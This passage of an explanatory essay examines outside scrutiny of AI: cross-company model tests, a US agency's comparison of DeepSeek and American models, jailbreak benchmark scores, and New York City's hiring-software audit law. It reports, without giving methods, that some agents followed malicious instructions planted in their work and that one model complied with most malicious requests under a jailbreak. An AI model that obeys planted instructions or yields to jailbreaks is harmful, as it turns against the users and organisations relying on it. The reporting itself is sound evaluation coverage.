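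Both companies warned against treating the results as a fair ranking. Each knew its own models much better and had built its tests while working on them, so the tests were probably best at finding the kinds of fault it already worried about. The exchange was worthwhile for the same reason, since a second company worries about different faults and can show a developer which ones it has neglected. However, the exchange couldn't have prevented the models' release, because they were already on sale.

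### An American agency tests Chinese models

CAISI, whose parent agency has promised to advocate for American interests, has no reason to be polite about Chinese AI. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, on 19 benchmarks:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
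- With a common jailbreaking technique, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights and CAISI could run them on its own machines. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models, according to the Future of Life Institute, while the leading American companies protect theirs. Uninvited evaluators can therefore examine the Chinese and French models much more deeply, and should expect to find more faults in them even if the American models are just as flawed.

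The method also made DeepSeek look worse in ways that may not matter to every reader. A hosted American model can have filters that downloaded weights lack, so comparing the two is fair for someone who plans to download the weights but less fair for someone who uses a hosted service with its own filters. CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones. The US commerce secretary immediately used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI, which shows what at least one of CAISI's superiors wanted from it.

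None of this makes CAISI's figures wrong. Security researchers at Cisco had already reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests, although Cisco sells security products and so had its own reason to publicise the danger. Stanford, which has less of a stake in the result, runs a benchmark that covers later models. In its May 2026 results for jailbreak resistance, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5.5 and 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Alibaba's Qwen model also scored 0.99, and the French company Mistral had the lowest score, 0.47. The weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek therefore seems real, but it isn't a weakness of Chinese models in general.

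American developers were treated differently. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had given their models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that the companies disclosed this themselves. The public could therefore hear about a fault in an American model as a story of successful cooperation, but hear about a fault in a Chinese model as a warning.

### New York City's hiring law

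New York City has tried to create public scrutiny by law. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor can't have helped build the software or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

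The audit compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the software selects 40% of men and 20% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.5. The law sets no passing score, so an employer with a very low ratio still complies if it publishes the figure. The audit does not check for other faults, such as discrimination against disabled or older applicants.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software,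 may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and then decide that the law doesn't apply. The published audits could then be more favourable than audits overall, as in the market for credit ratings.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

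This is one of the clearest paired comparisons available because two public bodies examined the same companies under the same law. Neither took money from the companies, so payment doesn't explain the gap. The Comptroller's staff had a reason to look harder, because each case the city agency had missed supported a finding that its enforcement was weak. They may also have had more time or expertise. The same motive could have produced false alarms, and the 17 violations they reported were only potential, since nobody had yet established that those companies broke the law. But even if half of the 17 were mistaken, the agency would still have missed most of the violations.

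Both reviews checked whether employers had done the required paperwork. Neither tested the hiring software, so neither could show whether the paid auditors had missed any discrimination. The city relied mainly on complaints to start investigations and received only two in the first two years. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and those who do can't see how it treated other applicants.
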